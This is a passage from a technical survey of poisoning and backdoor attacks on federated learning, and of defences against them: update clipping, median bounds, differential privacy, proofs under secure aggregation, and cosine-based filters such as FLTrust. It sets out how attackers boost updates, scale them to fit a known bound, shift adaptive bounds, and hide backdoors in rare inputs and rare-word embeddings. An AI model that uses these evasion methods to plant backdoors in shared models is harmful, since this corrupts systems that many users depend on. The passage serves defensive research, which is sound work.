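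Poisoned data can produce updates of ordinary length because a malicious client that follows the normal training procedure takes as many steps as an honest one, at the same learning rate, and most of its examples may be genuine. Some training methods, such as Adam, make the clients' step sizes even more similar. Adam divides each weight's correction by the recent size of that weight's corrections, so a weight typically moves by no more than about the learning rate in one step.

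*Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) studies water plants that use the Adam optimizer to jointly train an attack detector. The detector learns to reconstruct normal sensor readings and raises an alarm when its reconstruction is poor. Three of ten clients inserted recorded attacks or fabricated readings into a quarter of their training data, so that the detector would learn to treat those attacks as normal. Under plain averaging, the share of targeted attack readings that the detector flagged fell by 6.0 to 8.6 percentage points, depending on the type of poisoned data. The F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms over the whole test record, didn't fall.

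Nijsse and colleagues' results contradict the strong form of their claim that updates from fabricated readings are indistinguishable from honest ones. Krum never selected a poisoned update, though a random choice would have picked one 30% of the time. A trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest fifth of the values for each weight before averaging, kept only 34% of the poisoned contributions. If this figure refers to individual values, the trimmed mean would have kept about 60% of the values in a randomly chosen update. The poisoned updates must therefore have differed from the honest ones in some way, but neither result shows whether they were longer.

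Nijsse and colleagues also report that clipping admitted every poisoned update, which is expected because clipping admits all updates by design. The detector lost 2.7 to 6.5 points with clipping, somewhat less than with plain averaging, so the bound had some effect.

### What determines the size of an honest update

Each step of a client's training equals the learning rate times the gradient, which is the correction that one batch of examples calls for. If a client takes K steps at learning rate r and each gradient has length g, the length of its update depends on how well the steps agree:

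- If all the steps point the same way, the length is K × r × g.
- If they are all perpendicular, the length is √K × r × g.

In Krauß and Dmitrienko's default set-up, 2,560 images in batches of 64 make 40 steps per pass, or 400 over ten passes. With r = 0.01 and g = 1, the update would have a length of 4 if every step pointed in the same direction and 0.2 if the steps were all perpendicular to one another. The same settings can therefore produce lengths that differ twentyfold, depending on how consistently the data push the model in one direction. They also used momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next and can make a consistent series of steps up to ten times longer.

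The number of steps also varies if clients hold different amounts of data. A client with a tenth of the images takes 40 steps instead of 400, and its update would be between about a third and a tenth as long. A heavy phone user's update could exceed a fixed bound just because the phone has more data to train on. The server could fix the number of steps. It could also adjust the bound to each client's dataset size, but a malicious client could overstate that size to get a looser bound.

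The learning rate multiplies every step, so a distance bound from one task can't be reused for another. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained their image classifier at a rate of 0.1 and their word-prediction model at 20. The data also determine which weights can move. About 94% of the word-prediction model's weights belonged to individual words, and a client changed only those for words in its own text. A client with a large vocabulary would therefore change many more weights.

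Update lengths also change during training. Early on, the model makes the same mistakes on everyone's data, so gradients are large and consistent. Later, the steps increasingly cancel. Krauß and Dmitrienko found detection more accurate in later rounds. They explain that honest clients can head towards quite different solutions while the model is immature. Model replacement also works best late in training, because the attacker relies on honest updates cancelling. Bhagoji and colleagues call it ineffective before the model has converged, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues say it works in any round. An attacker who waits for convergence sends its longest update when honest updates are likely to be shorter and the difference in length greater.

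Honest clients still move away from a well-trained model. In the default test, local training lowered accuracy from G's 62.99% to an average of 57.58%, because each honest client's model fitted its own images and got worse on the other clients' images. Averaging the honest models raised accuracy to 63.57%, so most of the clients' individual changes must have cancelled out.

The effect was greater when roughly half of each client's images came from a single class. Starting from a G with the same accuracy, the honest models' accuracy fell to 47.15% on average, but combining them gave a model with 65.92% accuracy. These are accuracies, not distances, but they show that honest clients can change the model considerably and still improve the combined model. A server that rejected updates from poorly performing local models would lose some of this improvement.

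### Rare data and false alarms

An honest client with unusual data can resemble an attacker because both train on examples whose labels G gives a low probability. If a classifier assigns probability p to an example's label, standard training raises the score for that label in proportion to 1 − p. When G already gives the right label a probability of 0.95, this factor is 0.05. If a client has photographs of a rare kind of car and G gives "car" a probability of only 0.02, the factor is 0.98. It is also 0.98 if an attacker labels an ordinary car as a bird and G gives "bird" a probability of 0.02. The server never sees the photographs, so it cannot check which label is correct.

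The honest client's average force can even be larger than the attacker's. Suppose a tenth of an attacker's images are poisoned, as in Krauß and Dmitrienko's default test, and the other 90% are familiar to G. The attacker's average force is 0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.05, or about 0.14. For an honest client whose data are half unfamiliar, it is about 0.52. Forces from different examples can cancel, so the honest update may not be longer by the same ratio. But a client whose unfamiliar examples all require the same correction will take consistent steps and produce a long update.

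Krauß and Dmitrienko created such clients in their hardest test. They tossed a coin to decide whether each client would have any images of a given class, then chose the proportions at random. One client received 2,461 images of one class, 99 of another and none of the remaining eight. Another client had images from eight classes. With nine malicious clients and no defence, backdoor accuracy reached 77.37%, compared with 42.94% when all clients had the same mixture of classes. With the nine existing defences they compared, backdoor accuracy ranged from 52.75% to 89.55%.

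False alarms can also occur when clients' data are similar. In the clean-label test, where every client had the same number of images from each class, Krauß and Dmitrienko's filter removed all the malicious clients but also nine of the eleven honest ones. They attribute this to a single honest outlier in a round that already had the maximum number of attackers. They say they could not reproduce the result deliberately.

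Bagdasaryan and colleagues object to filters of this kind on principle. Federated learning exists to make use of diverse data, including unusual or poor-quality photographs and text messages. They conclude that the server should accept local models that have low accuracy and lie far from the previous global model, which makes poisoned models harder to detect. Their conclusion is strongest for federations of phones, because a federation of similar machines with similar data loses much less by rejecting outliers.

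### Where the two ranges overlap

The overlap between poisoned and honest update lengths depends on the attacker's share of the clients and on how much honest lengths vary. Suppose honest lengths follow a bell curve and the server sets its bound to reject 1% of honest updates. The bound is then about 2.6 in a uniform federation, where honest lengths have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.25, and about 5.3 in a more varied one, where the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1. The round has 20 clients, and the attackers want to install a model at a distance of 2 from G.

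| Attack | Length of each poisoned update | Uniform federation | Varied federation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One client, fully boosted | 40 | rejected | rejected |
| Nine clients sharing the boost | 4.4 | rejected | accepted |
| Nine clients, no boost | 2 | accepted | accepted |
| One client, no boost | 2 | accepted | accepted |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern agrees with the experiments. A lone attacker who boosts fully is easy to separate from honest clients, provided the original update was not tiny. Nine attackers who share the boost can be detected only when honest updates have similar lengths. Unboosted updates cannot be distinguished from honest ones by length in either federation. A single unboosted attacker has very little influence, though, since it moves the global model by only 2/20, or 0.1.

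Assuming a bell curve probably makes the test look better than it is. If a few honest clients have much more data than the rest, update lengths will have a long upper tail, and the server must raise the bound to keep false alarms at 1%. Even at that rate, in a round with 20 honest clients whose lengths vary independently, the chance of rejecting at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If the same clients have unusual data in every round, the server will keep rejecting them, and the model will learn little from their data.

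An update's size is most informative in large federations with few attackers. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a round of 50 phones will rarely contain more than one attacker. The attacker must multiply its update by about 50 to replace the model in that round. It can avoid sending such a large update by poisoning its data and waiting to take part again, but this approach needed twenty times as many malicious clients in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' image test. In a federation of 20 hospitals, nine colluding members could plant a backdoor without any of them sending an unusually large update.

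## Limiting or rejecting updates by size

Even where poisoned and honest updates overlap in length, a server can limit how far any one client moves the model. It sets a bound M on the length of an update and applies one of two rules:

- Filtering: discard δ if ‖δ‖ > M.
- Clipping: δ ← δ · min(1, M/‖δ‖), which shortens a long update to length M and keeps its direction.

With M = 2, both rules leave an honest update of length 1.5 unchanged. Filtering discards a fully boosted update of length 40, while clipping multiplies it by 0.05 and includes it in the average at length 2. If a client with unusual data sends an honest update of length 3, filtering discards that too, and clipping shortens it by a third.

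Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) argue in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* that clipping and filtering are equivalent against an attacker who knows the maximum allowed length, M, because such an attacker never sends a longer update. Filtering still affects honest clients more, because it discards their long updates instead of shortening them. The rules also differ against an attacker who doesn't know M. Filtering discards a poisoned update that is even slightly too long, whereas clipping shortens it to exactly M, so the attacker never has to guess the bound. Sun and colleagues mention that the server could choose M at random, but this would mainly help a server that filters.

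### Choosing the bound

The simplest choice is a fixed M, set before training, though its value depends heavily on the task. Sun and colleagues stopped an attack on a digit classifier with M = 3. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, used 5 for an image classifier, Bagdasaryan and colleagues used 15 in a test of privacy clipping, and *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) used 0.5 for a text model. The bound of 0.5 came from a search for values that didn't lower ordinary accuracy, on the grounds that an operator wouldn't accept a loss. An operator with test data can run such a search, but can't measure how well each value stops a backdoor with an unknown trigger. A fixed bound also tends to become looser during training, because honest updates usually get shorter.

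The server can instead set M to the median length of the current round's updates. According to Fenaux and colleagues, the defence FLAME does this after removing updates that point in unusual directions. A median bound adjusts to the stage of training, but it shortens about half of the updates in every round, even when nobody is attacking.

Attackers can also move the median. With eleven honest clients and nine malicious ones, nine very long updates raise the median of all 20 to the average of the two longest honest lengths, while nine very short updates lower it to the average of the two shortest. If honest lengths range from 1 to 5, the attackers can choose between a loose bound of up to 5 and a tight one that removes most of the honest clients' influence. They cannot push the bound outside the honest range, and a lone attacker can hardly move it.

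A third method is to set M from earlier rounds, for example to the 90th percentile of recent update lengths. The server must record these lengths before clipping, because clipped lengths never exceed the current bound and M could then never rise. If the server cannot see individual lengths, each client can report whether its update exceeded M, and the server can adjust M until the intended share of clients answers yes. Malicious clients can lie, but each can change the count by only one. Because M is set before the round begins, updates sent in that round cannot affect it. M will lag behind if the lengths of honest updates change suddenly, for instance when the server lowers the clients' learning rate.

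### Small pushes over many rounds

Clipping limits a client's influence in one round, but an attacker may take part in many. When the server averages n updates, each client can move the model by at most M/n. If k malicious clients push in the same direction for T rounds, they can move it by at most

T × k × M / n

The table uses M = 2 and n = 20.

| Malicious clients in every round | Largest push per round | Largest total after 20 rounds |
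|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 18 |

If the attacker's target model is at a distance of 2 from the starting model, a lone attacker could reach it in 20 rounds and nine attackers could reach it in three. Nine aligned attackers can also outweigh the honest majority, because they move the model by 9 × 2/20, or 0.9, per round, while eleven honest clients with mutually perpendicular updates of length 2 move it by only √11 × 2/20, or about 0.33.

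These totals assume that honest training doesn't push back. In practice, honest clients may hold examples that contradict the attacker's, and training on them undoes part of the change. Suppose that honest training removes a fraction c of the accumulated poisoned change, s, in each round:

s ← (1 − c) × s + k × M / n

The change then levels off at kM/(nc). For a lone attacker, who adds 0.1 per round, the limit is 1 if c is 10%, so the attacker never reaches the desired model. If c is 2%, the limit is 5, and the attacker passes a distance of 2 in the 26th round. Nine attackers pass it in the third round in either case. Real training is less regular, but in the formula the limit depends as much on the amount of honest correction as on M. Halving M halves the attacker's push, but it may also weaken the correction if the bound shortens honest updates too.

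In a large federation, the server rarely picks the same attacker twice in a row. If a share f of all clients is malicious, the average push per round is f × M, however many clients take part in each round. With f = 0.1% and M = 2, the average push is 0.002. Without correction, these pushes could add up to 10 over 5,000 rounds, but with a correction rate c of 10%, the average poisoned change would stay near 0.02.

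### Common inputs and rare inputs

The early disagreement over clipping was largely about how strongly honest clients' updates counteract the attacker's. Sun and colleagues tested clipping on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with about 100 images per person and 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to read 7s by certain writers as 1s. Unlike earlier experimenters, they allowed honest clients to hold correctly labelled 7s by those writers.

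Their attacker knew M. It trained a backdoored model while staying very close to G, then boosted the update to the permitted length. For bounds of 3, 5 and 10, the update could be no longer than 0.1, 0.17 and 0.33 before boosting. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, so even the tightest bound affected few honest clients. With one attacker in every round, M = 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of main-task accuracy. M = 5 alone didn't stop it, but adding a little random noise to the model made the backdoor less effective. The attack was also much less effective when malicious clients made up under 1% of the federation. Sun and colleagues cautioned that an attacker who planned over several rounds might do better.

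*Attack of the Tails* challenged clipping in 2020 with backdoors on rare inputs that few or no honest clients hold. Its attackers labelled Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, 7s from old Swedish church records as 1s, and positive tweets about a Greek film director as negative. They took part once every ten rounds. Attackers who kept their updates within the clipping bound succeeded with all these backdoors. Even attackers who only poisoned their data and did not limit the length of their updates succeeded, probably by adding part of the backdoor each time they took part.

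In the tests with photographs and tweets, each round had ten clients, so one attacker every ten rounds contributed 1% of all updates. The attacker Sun and colleagues stopped contributed 3.3%. The tasks and bounds differed, but the comparison suggests the choice of input mattered more than the number of attacks.

A further test supports this explanation. When honest clients held half of the rare examples, with correct labels, the backdoor weakened but still worked fairly well. It weakened further when they held 90%. Giving honest clients these examples raises c in the formula above. Less frequent attacks took longer, but the backdoor still entered the model if training continued long enough. The attackers had to mix rare examples with ordinary ones, because training on the rare examples alone made the attack weak.

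*Attack of the Tails* also gives a theoretical reason why a backdoor may need only a small change in weights. Suppose that an attacker could already get the desired wrong answer on each of N inputs by altering the input slightly, by a distance of at most ε. The theorem says that the attacker can get the same answers on the unaltered inputs by changing one layer's weights from W to W′, where

‖W − W′‖ ≤ ε × √N / ρ

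and the model's answers on a chosen set of ordinary inputs stay the same. The number ρ is small when the layer responds to some of these inputs in nearly the same way, which makes the bound on the weight change looser. This favours inputs that look unlike ordinary ones. The theorem assumes that the layer's responses to all the inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many units in the layer as there are inputs. A layer with 512 units can satisfy this for at most 512 inputs, so the theorem doesn't show that a small change would preserve the model's answers on a whole training set.

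Lycklama and colleagues tested common and rare inputs side by side and largely reconciled the two results. On common inputs, such as ordinary 7s or green cars, a single client could plant a backdoor in one round by boosting its update 30-fold or 100-fold. Limiting update length to 4 for digits and 5 for photographs prevented this, even when the attacker adapted to the limit. Without a bound, an attacker who returned in every round kept backdoor accuracy above 95% on digits and 80% on photographs. Bounds of 1 for digits and 5 for photographs stopped this attack with hardly any loss of main-task accuracy. A bound based on the median could also work. However, limiting length had little effect on backdoors for rare inputs.

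The same weakness appears in text models. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* hid a backdoor in the embeddings of rare words, the weights that represent those words in the model. Honest clients seldom use rare words, so they seldom change these weights back. Clipping loose enough to preserve ordinary accuracy slowed the backdoor slightly during training, but the backdoor's final accuracy was nearly the same as without clipping. A tighter bound weakened the backdoor but also lowered accuracy on ordinary text.

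Stricter filters stop some of these attacks, but they also reject honest clients with rare data. *Attack of the Tails* gave ten honest clients correctly labelled pictures of Southwest planes and filtered updates with Krum, which never chose an update from any of them. Multi-Krum, a variant that averages several updates, accepted their updates only when more than one of these clients appeared in the same round. In another test, one honest client had 588 extra pictures of planes from the airline WOW. Krum rejected both the attacker and this client, and the resulting model classified the WOW planes poorly.

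### Small and large shares of attackers

Shejwalkar and colleagues also defended clipping, based on tests with far fewer attackers than most earlier experiments had used. They simulated federations of 1,000 to 34,000 clients, with 25 to 50 in each round. Their strongest attackers trained the model to make more mistakes, then scaled the update down to the clipping bound, which the researchers assumed the attackers knew. With up to 1% of clients malicious, clipping kept the loss of accuracy below one percentage point on all three datasets.

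They also tested slow poisoning over 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients malicious. Accuracy fell by less than five points with clipping, a modest loss for such a long attack, and didn't fall at all with Multi-Krum or a trimmed mean. This difference is expected, since clipping includes part of every poisoned update, while the other two methods can exclude much of it.

Clipping also takes much less computation than many filters. The server needs to read each update only once to clip it, while Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates. A round with 5,000 clients has about 12.5 million pairs, and Multi-Krum must compare every weight in the model for each one. In a test with 1,000 clients and no attack, clipping gave the same accuracy as plain averaging, 86.6%, while Krum gave 46.9%.

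To defend against data poisoning, Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend limiting how many examples each client may train on. They found that training on more mislabelled examples increased both the error and the length of the update, so this cap also indirectly limits the update's length. The server cannot see how many examples a client has, but software on the device can enforce the cap unless the attacker controls that software.

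All these experiments tested untargeted attacks, so they do not show that clipping stops rare-input backdoors. Every honest client's update counteracts an attack that lowers accuracy on every kind of input, but honest updates may do almost nothing to counteract a backdoor on one airline's planes.

More recent work has found clipping insufficient in small federations with attackers in every round. In 2025, Fenaux and colleagues tested it with 20 clients training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With clipping, one malicious client that scaled its update to exactly M reached 90.49% backdoor accuracy, and eight reached 99.97%. With no defence, one reached 99.62%. The researchers report that a bound tight enough to stop the single attacker would greatly reduce ordinary accuracy. FLAME, which combines a median bound with a check on direction, resisted one attacker, but two reached 55.61% and eight reached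 98.25%.

One client in 20 is 5% of a federation, whereas Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% realistic for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. The 2025 result therefore doesn't contradict theirs for phones, but it does conflict with the idea that clipping can protect 20 hospitals from one hostile member. It also seems at odds with the success of Lycklama and colleagues against a single attacker among 40 clients, but their attacker made up only 2.5% of clients and targeted common inputs. If the 2025 backdoor used an artificial trigger, honest clients would have had no examples to correct it with.

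Some newer attacks stay below the length limit. *MARS* (Wan, Ning and colleagues, 2025) measured updates from the 3DFed attack in a federation of 20 clients, four of them malicious. The poisoned updates could be shorter than the honest ones, so a length limit left them unchanged.

### Layer sizes and client records

A server can compare update sizes one layer at a time and use each client's record from earlier rounds. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *DeFL*, do both. They begin with the gradient g that a client computes for a layer and estimate how much one training step at learning rate r reduces the client's error:

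estimated reduction = r × ‖g‖²

After a single step, the layer's update has length r‖g‖, so this estimate equals the squared length divided by r. After many steps, the estimate can differ from that value.

For each layer, the server looks for clients whose values are far from the others'. It first flags clients that are outliers in every layer. If there are none, it lowers the required number of layers one at a time until it flags a client. This reduces the chance of missing an attacker who stands out in only some layers, but the server then flags at least one client in every round, even when all of them are honest.

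Yan and colleagues limit the damage from these false alarms by removing flagged clients only during what they call critical learning periods. These are mostly early stages of training, when bad updates can do permanent harm to the final model. The server assumes it is in such a period if the total of the layer estimates rises by at least 5% from one round to the next. Outside these periods, it reduces a client's weight in the average according to that client's record:

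weight = α / (α + β)

Here α is one plus the number of rounds in which the client passed, and β is one plus the number of rounds in which the server flagged it. A client flagged in two of ten rounds has a weight of 9/12, or 0.75, which the server then combines with the size of the client's dataset. These records are most useful when the same clients return regularly, as hospitals would. A phone may take part too rarely to build up a useful record.

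In tests with AlexNet on very heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data, four kinds of untargeted attack lowered accuracy by 4.6 to 9.8 percentage points under DeFL, 11.3 to 18.3 points under FLDetector, and 34.3 to 45.0 points under the trimmed mean. FLDetector predicts each client's next update from its past ones and flags clients that depart from the prediction. DeFL's smaller losses support looking at layers and records together, but they don't show how much each contributed. Yan and colleagues did not aim to stop backdoors.

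### Clipping for privacy

Operators may clip updates for privacy even if they aren't worried about poisoning. Differential privacy guarantees that one participant's data cannot greatly change the probability of any training outcome. To extend this guarantee to all of a client's data, the server clips each update to size M, averages the n results and adds random noise. The noise must be large enough to hide a change of about M/n, the most that one client can contribute. Without clipping, a client could contribute any amount, and no fixed level of noise would hide it.

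The same limit applies to a malicious client's contribution. In the simplest form of the guarantee, adding or removing one client can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. If a backdoor had a 1% chance of appearing without the attacker, then with ε = 1 a single attacker could raise that chance to at most 2.7%. For k attackers the factor is e^(kε). With five attackers it is about 148, which puts the upper bound for this backdoor above 100%, so the guarantee no longer limits its probability.

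In practice, clipping and noise can reduce poisoning beyond what this formula guarantees, but they often leave much of the backdoor in place. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that their attack still worked under differentially private training when the attacker controlled at least 5% of the participants in a single round. Clipping weakened the attack more than noise did because the boosted update had a large norm. Settings strict enough to stop the backdoor also greatly reduced main-task accuracy.

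*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) compared clipping with and without added noise on Reddit comments. With clipping at M = 10, backdoor accuracy on three tasks was about 62%, 60% and 70%. Adding a small amount of noise lowered the first two figures to 57% and 55%, although this noise was too weak to give reasonable privacy. When clients added privacy noise to their own updates, with ε = 1.7, the three figures were 45%, 43% and 55%. However, stronger noise can also reduce accuracy on the main task. In a different test, main-task accuracy was 62% with noise added by the clients, significantly lower than with clipping alone.

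Noise can also reduce accuracy more on some images than on others. In the experiments in *Attack of the Tails*, adding more noise weakened the Southwest backdoor, but it also reduced accuracy on correctly labelled Southwest planes more than on ordinary images. Noise can erase a rare pattern more easily because the model learns it from few examples.

### Proving a bound under secure aggregation

Under secure aggregation, the server cannot measure the length of each update. It could ask clients to clip their own updates, but malicious clients would ignore the request. Sun and colleagues suggested in 2019 that clients could prove cryptographically that they had obeyed the bound, and noted that researchers were still looking for an efficient way to do this. Lycklama and colleagues built such a system, RoFL, in 2021. In outline, it works as follows:

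1. The server announces M, and honest clients clip their own updates.
2. For each change in a weight, x, the client picks a random number r and sends a commitment, C = gˣhʳ, where g and h are public. The commitment hides x, and the client cannot later substitute another value.
3. The client sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that the hidden values obey the bound without revealing anything else about them.
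4. The server checks the proofs and multiplies the commitments together. Since exponents add up under multiplication, the product is a commitment to the sum of the updates. The server can therefore check that the clients used the same values in the proofs and in the aggregation.

The third step can enforce two kinds of bound. A limit on the largest change requires every x to lie between −b and b. A limit on Euclidean length requires the squares of all the changes to sum to at most M². The two are useful together because a length limit of 2 alone lets an attacker change a single weight by 2. The limit on the largest change prevents this, but it is a poor way to restrict length because it allows a length of up to b√d in a model with d weights. ResNet-18 has eleven million weights, so b would have to be about 0.0006 to guarantee a length of at most 2.

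RoFL uses a proof system called Bulletproofs. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024), the size of a proof grows with the logarithm of the number of values, but the time to create and check it grows linearly. Computation is therefore a bigger obstacle than communication when a model has millions of weights. Lycklama and colleagues changed the machine-learning side of the system to reduce the number of values the server has to check.

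An honest client clips a long update to length M and still contributes, while the server rejects any client that cannot prove its update is within the bound. A valid proof shows only that an update is short enough, so an attacker can still send a poisoned update of length M in every round, and the earlier calculations for one or nine attackers still apply. The server must announce M before it receives the proofs, which makes a fixed bound or one learned from earlier rounds easier to use than the current round's median.

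A malicious client may also try to disrupt the protocol. In *Armadillo*, Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025) point out that RoFL has to abandon an aggregation when it detects such disruption, so one client could repeatedly halt training. Their system removes the disruptive client's contribution and finishes the sum. Each client first encrypts its update and sends it to the server, which adds up the encrypted updates without decrypting them. A small committee of clients then helps the server recover the sum of the encryption keys, which decrypts only the total. The keys are much shorter than the updates, so this second sum takes little computation.

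Ma and colleagues compare Armadillo with RoFL and two other systems, EIFFeL and ACORN-robust. In the table, ℓ is the number of weights, n the number of clients and C the committee size. The formulas show how the work grows, not the actual running time.

| System | Message rounds per aggregation | Work for an ordinary client | Finishes despite disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL | 4 | ℓn² | yes |
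| RoFL | 6 | ℓ log n | no |
| ACORN-robust | 6 + log n | ℓ log n + log² n | yes |
| Armadillo | 3 | ℓ + C | yes |

The number of message rounds matters because the server has to wait for slow devices in each round. With 1,000 clients, ACORN-robust needs 9 to 13 rounds for a single aggregation. Armadillo always needs three and was up to 8.9 times as fast overall, although its clients did about 1.6 times as much computation.

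Armadillo's privacy guarantee assumes that the server follows the protocol, though it may try to learn what it can from the messages. Ma and colleagues chose their settings for federations in which at most 5% of clients are malicious and at most 5% drop out. In a round with 20 clients, that allows for one attacker, while many poisoning experiments use nine.

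## Judging updates by direction

A limit on length treats all updates of equal length alike, even when they push the model towards different behaviour. Take a model with two weights. Raising the first makes it better at recognising cars, and raising the second makes it more likely to answer "bird" when a picture contains a small mark. Three clients each send an update of length 2:

- Client A, honest, sends (2, 0).
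- Client B, honest, sends (1.6, −1.2).
- Client C, malicious, sends (1.2, 1.6), which improves car recognition and also plants a backdoor.

The cosine is 0.8 between A and B, 0.6 between A and C, and 0 between B and C. These values separate C only slightly from the honest clients, because C is also doing the main task. In a real model, the backdoor may be a smaller part of the update. For example, if a malicious client adds a perpendicular change of length 0.5 to an honest update of length 2, the result has a cosine of 0.97 with the honest update.

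Defences that judge an update by its direction measure the cosine between the update and a reference. They differ mainly in the reference they use, which can be the previous global model, an update the server trusts, or the other clients' updates. Boosting an update scales it up without changing any of these cosines, so these defences usually limit the update's length as well.

### Directions in millions of dimensions

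Two random vectors with many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, whereas in a plane they are often close to parallel or opposite. Suppose one vector points along the first axis and the other has length 1 and a random direction. The cosine of the angle between them is the first entry of the random vector. The squares of its d entries add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/d. The typical size of the cosine is therefore 1/√d, which is about 0.7 in two dimensions, 0.1 in a hundred, and 0.0003 for the eleven million weights of ResNet-18.

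Honest updates are not random, since all the clients are training the same model for the same task. Suppose each honest update consists of a shared part of length c and an individual part of length u. If the individual parts are independent, they are nearly perpendicular to one another and to the shared part, so the cosine between two honest updates is about

c² / (c² + u²)

Malicious clients may do the same training and add a backdoor part of length b, which they have in common. The cosine between two malicious updates is then about

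(c² + b²) / (c² + b² + u²)

and the cosine between an honest update and a malicious one is about

c² / √((c² + u²)(c² + b² + u²))

The table uses b = 2.

| Clients' data | Two honest clients | Two malicious clients | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar (c = 2, u = 1) | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Varied (c = 1, u = 3) | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.08 |

A server that required updates to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with one another would accept all the honest clients in the first federation and none in the second, so a fixed threshold doesn't carry over between federations. When clients have similar data, the server can look for updates that stand apart from the honest majority. When their data vary, honest updates differ from each other almost as much as they differ from malicious ones, so it is more useful to look for updates that are unusually similar to one another.

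Honest clients' updates can point in very different directions. In a round with 16 honest clients, Wan and colleagues found one pair whose updates had a cosine similarity of 0.77 and another pair at −0.54. Independent updates in a large model would almost never have similarities this far from zero. Updates from four malicious clients running the 3DFed attack had similarities of about −0.08 with one another and with honest updates, well within the honest range. No cut-off on pairwise cosine similarity could have separated the two groups in that round.

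### Comparison with the previous global model

CosDefense, the last-layer filter by Yaldiz and colleagues, scores each client by the absolute value of cos(δ, G). The server rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, then rejects every client whose score is at or above the mean. The rescaling doesn't change which clients are rejected.

Suppose seven honest clients have scores evenly spaced from 0.01 to 0.04, and three malicious clients score 0.30. The mean is about 0.11, so the server rejects exactly the three attackers. Without the attackers, the mean is 0.025, and the server rejects four of the seven honest clients. Because the highest score is never below the mean, the filter rejects at least one client in every round. An attacker with a very high score can also cause the server to accept other attackers. If one attacker scores 1 and the other two score 0.1, the mean rises to about 0.14, and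 the server accepts the other two.

Yaldiz and colleagues tested CosDefense against inner product manipulation, an untargeted attack meant to make the average update point against the honest one. They used 100 clients, ten per round, and 30% of the participants began attacking in round 200. After 1,000 rounds, the model's accuracy with CosDefense was 83.37% on handwritten digits, 67.63% on pictures of clothing and 52.02% on CIFAR-10. With clipping followed by a median, accuracy was only 19% to 21%, and with Krum it was no better than guessing. The differences are large, but every attacker used the same method and none tried to plant a backdoor.

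A backdoor is harder for this test to detect because its update need not point along or against the existing weights. Most directions in a large model are nearly perpendicular to G, so a poisoned update in one of them scores close to zero. Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*, evaluated a similar test on its own, rejecting clients whose updates had an unusually high or low cosine with G over the whole model. On CIFAR-10, backdoor accuracy was 3.82% with identically distributed data but 77.58% with heterogeneous data, not much below the 86.33% under plain averaging.

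### Comparison with a trusted update

The previous global model shows where training has got to, but not which way it should go next. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, obtain a direction for the next step from the server's root dataset, typically 100 clean examples. In each round the server trains on it from G as a client would, which gives a server update δ₀. Each client's trust score is

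tᵢ = max(0, cos(δᵢ, δ₀))

so a client whose update points away from the server's has no influence. The server then rescales every update to the length of δ₀ and averages the results, weighted by trust:

G′ = G + Σ tᵢ (‖δ₀‖ / ‖δᵢ‖) δᵢ / Σ tᵢ

If δ₀ is (2, 0) in the two-weight example, clients A, B and C have trust scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.6. Boosting doesn't help C, because the server again shortens its update to length 2. But C still has a quarter of the total weight, compared with a third under plain averaging. FLTrust reduces the influence of an attacker who also does the main task, but doesn't exclude the attacker.

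Cao and colleagues made a fifth of the clients malicious in their main tests. On CIFAR-10, a fully boosted backdoor succeeded on 100% of triggered images under plain averaging, 96% under both the trimmed mean and the median, and 2% under FLTrust. FLTrust's error on ordinary images was 18%, compared with 16% for plain averaging without an attack. In these tests, every client took part in every round and made just one training step. Honest clients that train for longer can drift further apart, which would make their trust scores less reliable.

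Cao and colleagues also removed parts of the method in turn, using handwritten digits spread unevenly over the clients:

| Version | Error without attack | Error under untargeted attacks | Error under boosted backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full FLTrust | 5% | 5–6% | 5% |
| Negative scores kept | 28% | 90% | 94% |
| No change of length | 5% | 6–8% | 94% |
| Only long updates shortened | 6% | 6% | 6% |

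Removing the length rule did little harm until an attacker scaled up its updates, and then the model failed. The trust score alone could not limit the effect of a long update. Keeping negative scores hurt the model even without an attacker, probably because positive and negative scores can nearly cancel in the denominator and make the average enormous.

Shortening only the long updates worked almost as well as giving all updates the same length, and it may be safer. Cao and colleagues lengthen short updates because they assume these usually come from honest clients, but some poisoned updates, such as those 3DFed can produce, are shorter than honest ones.

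FLTrust doesn't need most clients to be honest, and in tests on handwritten digits it withstood existing attacks with up to 90% of clients malicious. Cao and colleagues also designed an untargeted attack against FLTrust, assuming the attacker knew the server's update and every client's. With 40% of clients malicious, the model stayed about as accurate as an unattacked one on all six datasets, and on some it did so even with 60%. They acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist. They also prove a limit on how far any number of attackers can move the final model from the best one, but the proof assumes a loss function with a single minimum, which neural networks don't have.

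FLTrust depends on the server's trusted data. Cao and colleagues tested this by drawing a growing share of the trusted examples from one class, where an even share would be 10%. Under the attack designed against FLTrust, the error on digits was 8% when that class made up 40% of the trusted data, 13% at 60% and 90% at 80%. On CIFAR-10, the error was 27% at 40% and 68% at 60%, and at 80% the model failed even without an attack.

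When client data vary widely, honest updates can be nearly perpendicular to the server's and receive small trust scores. The server divides each score by the total, so a client's weight depends on how its score compares with the others. An attacker with a cosine of 0.2 would have four times the weight of an honest client with 0.05.

### Comparison with the other clients

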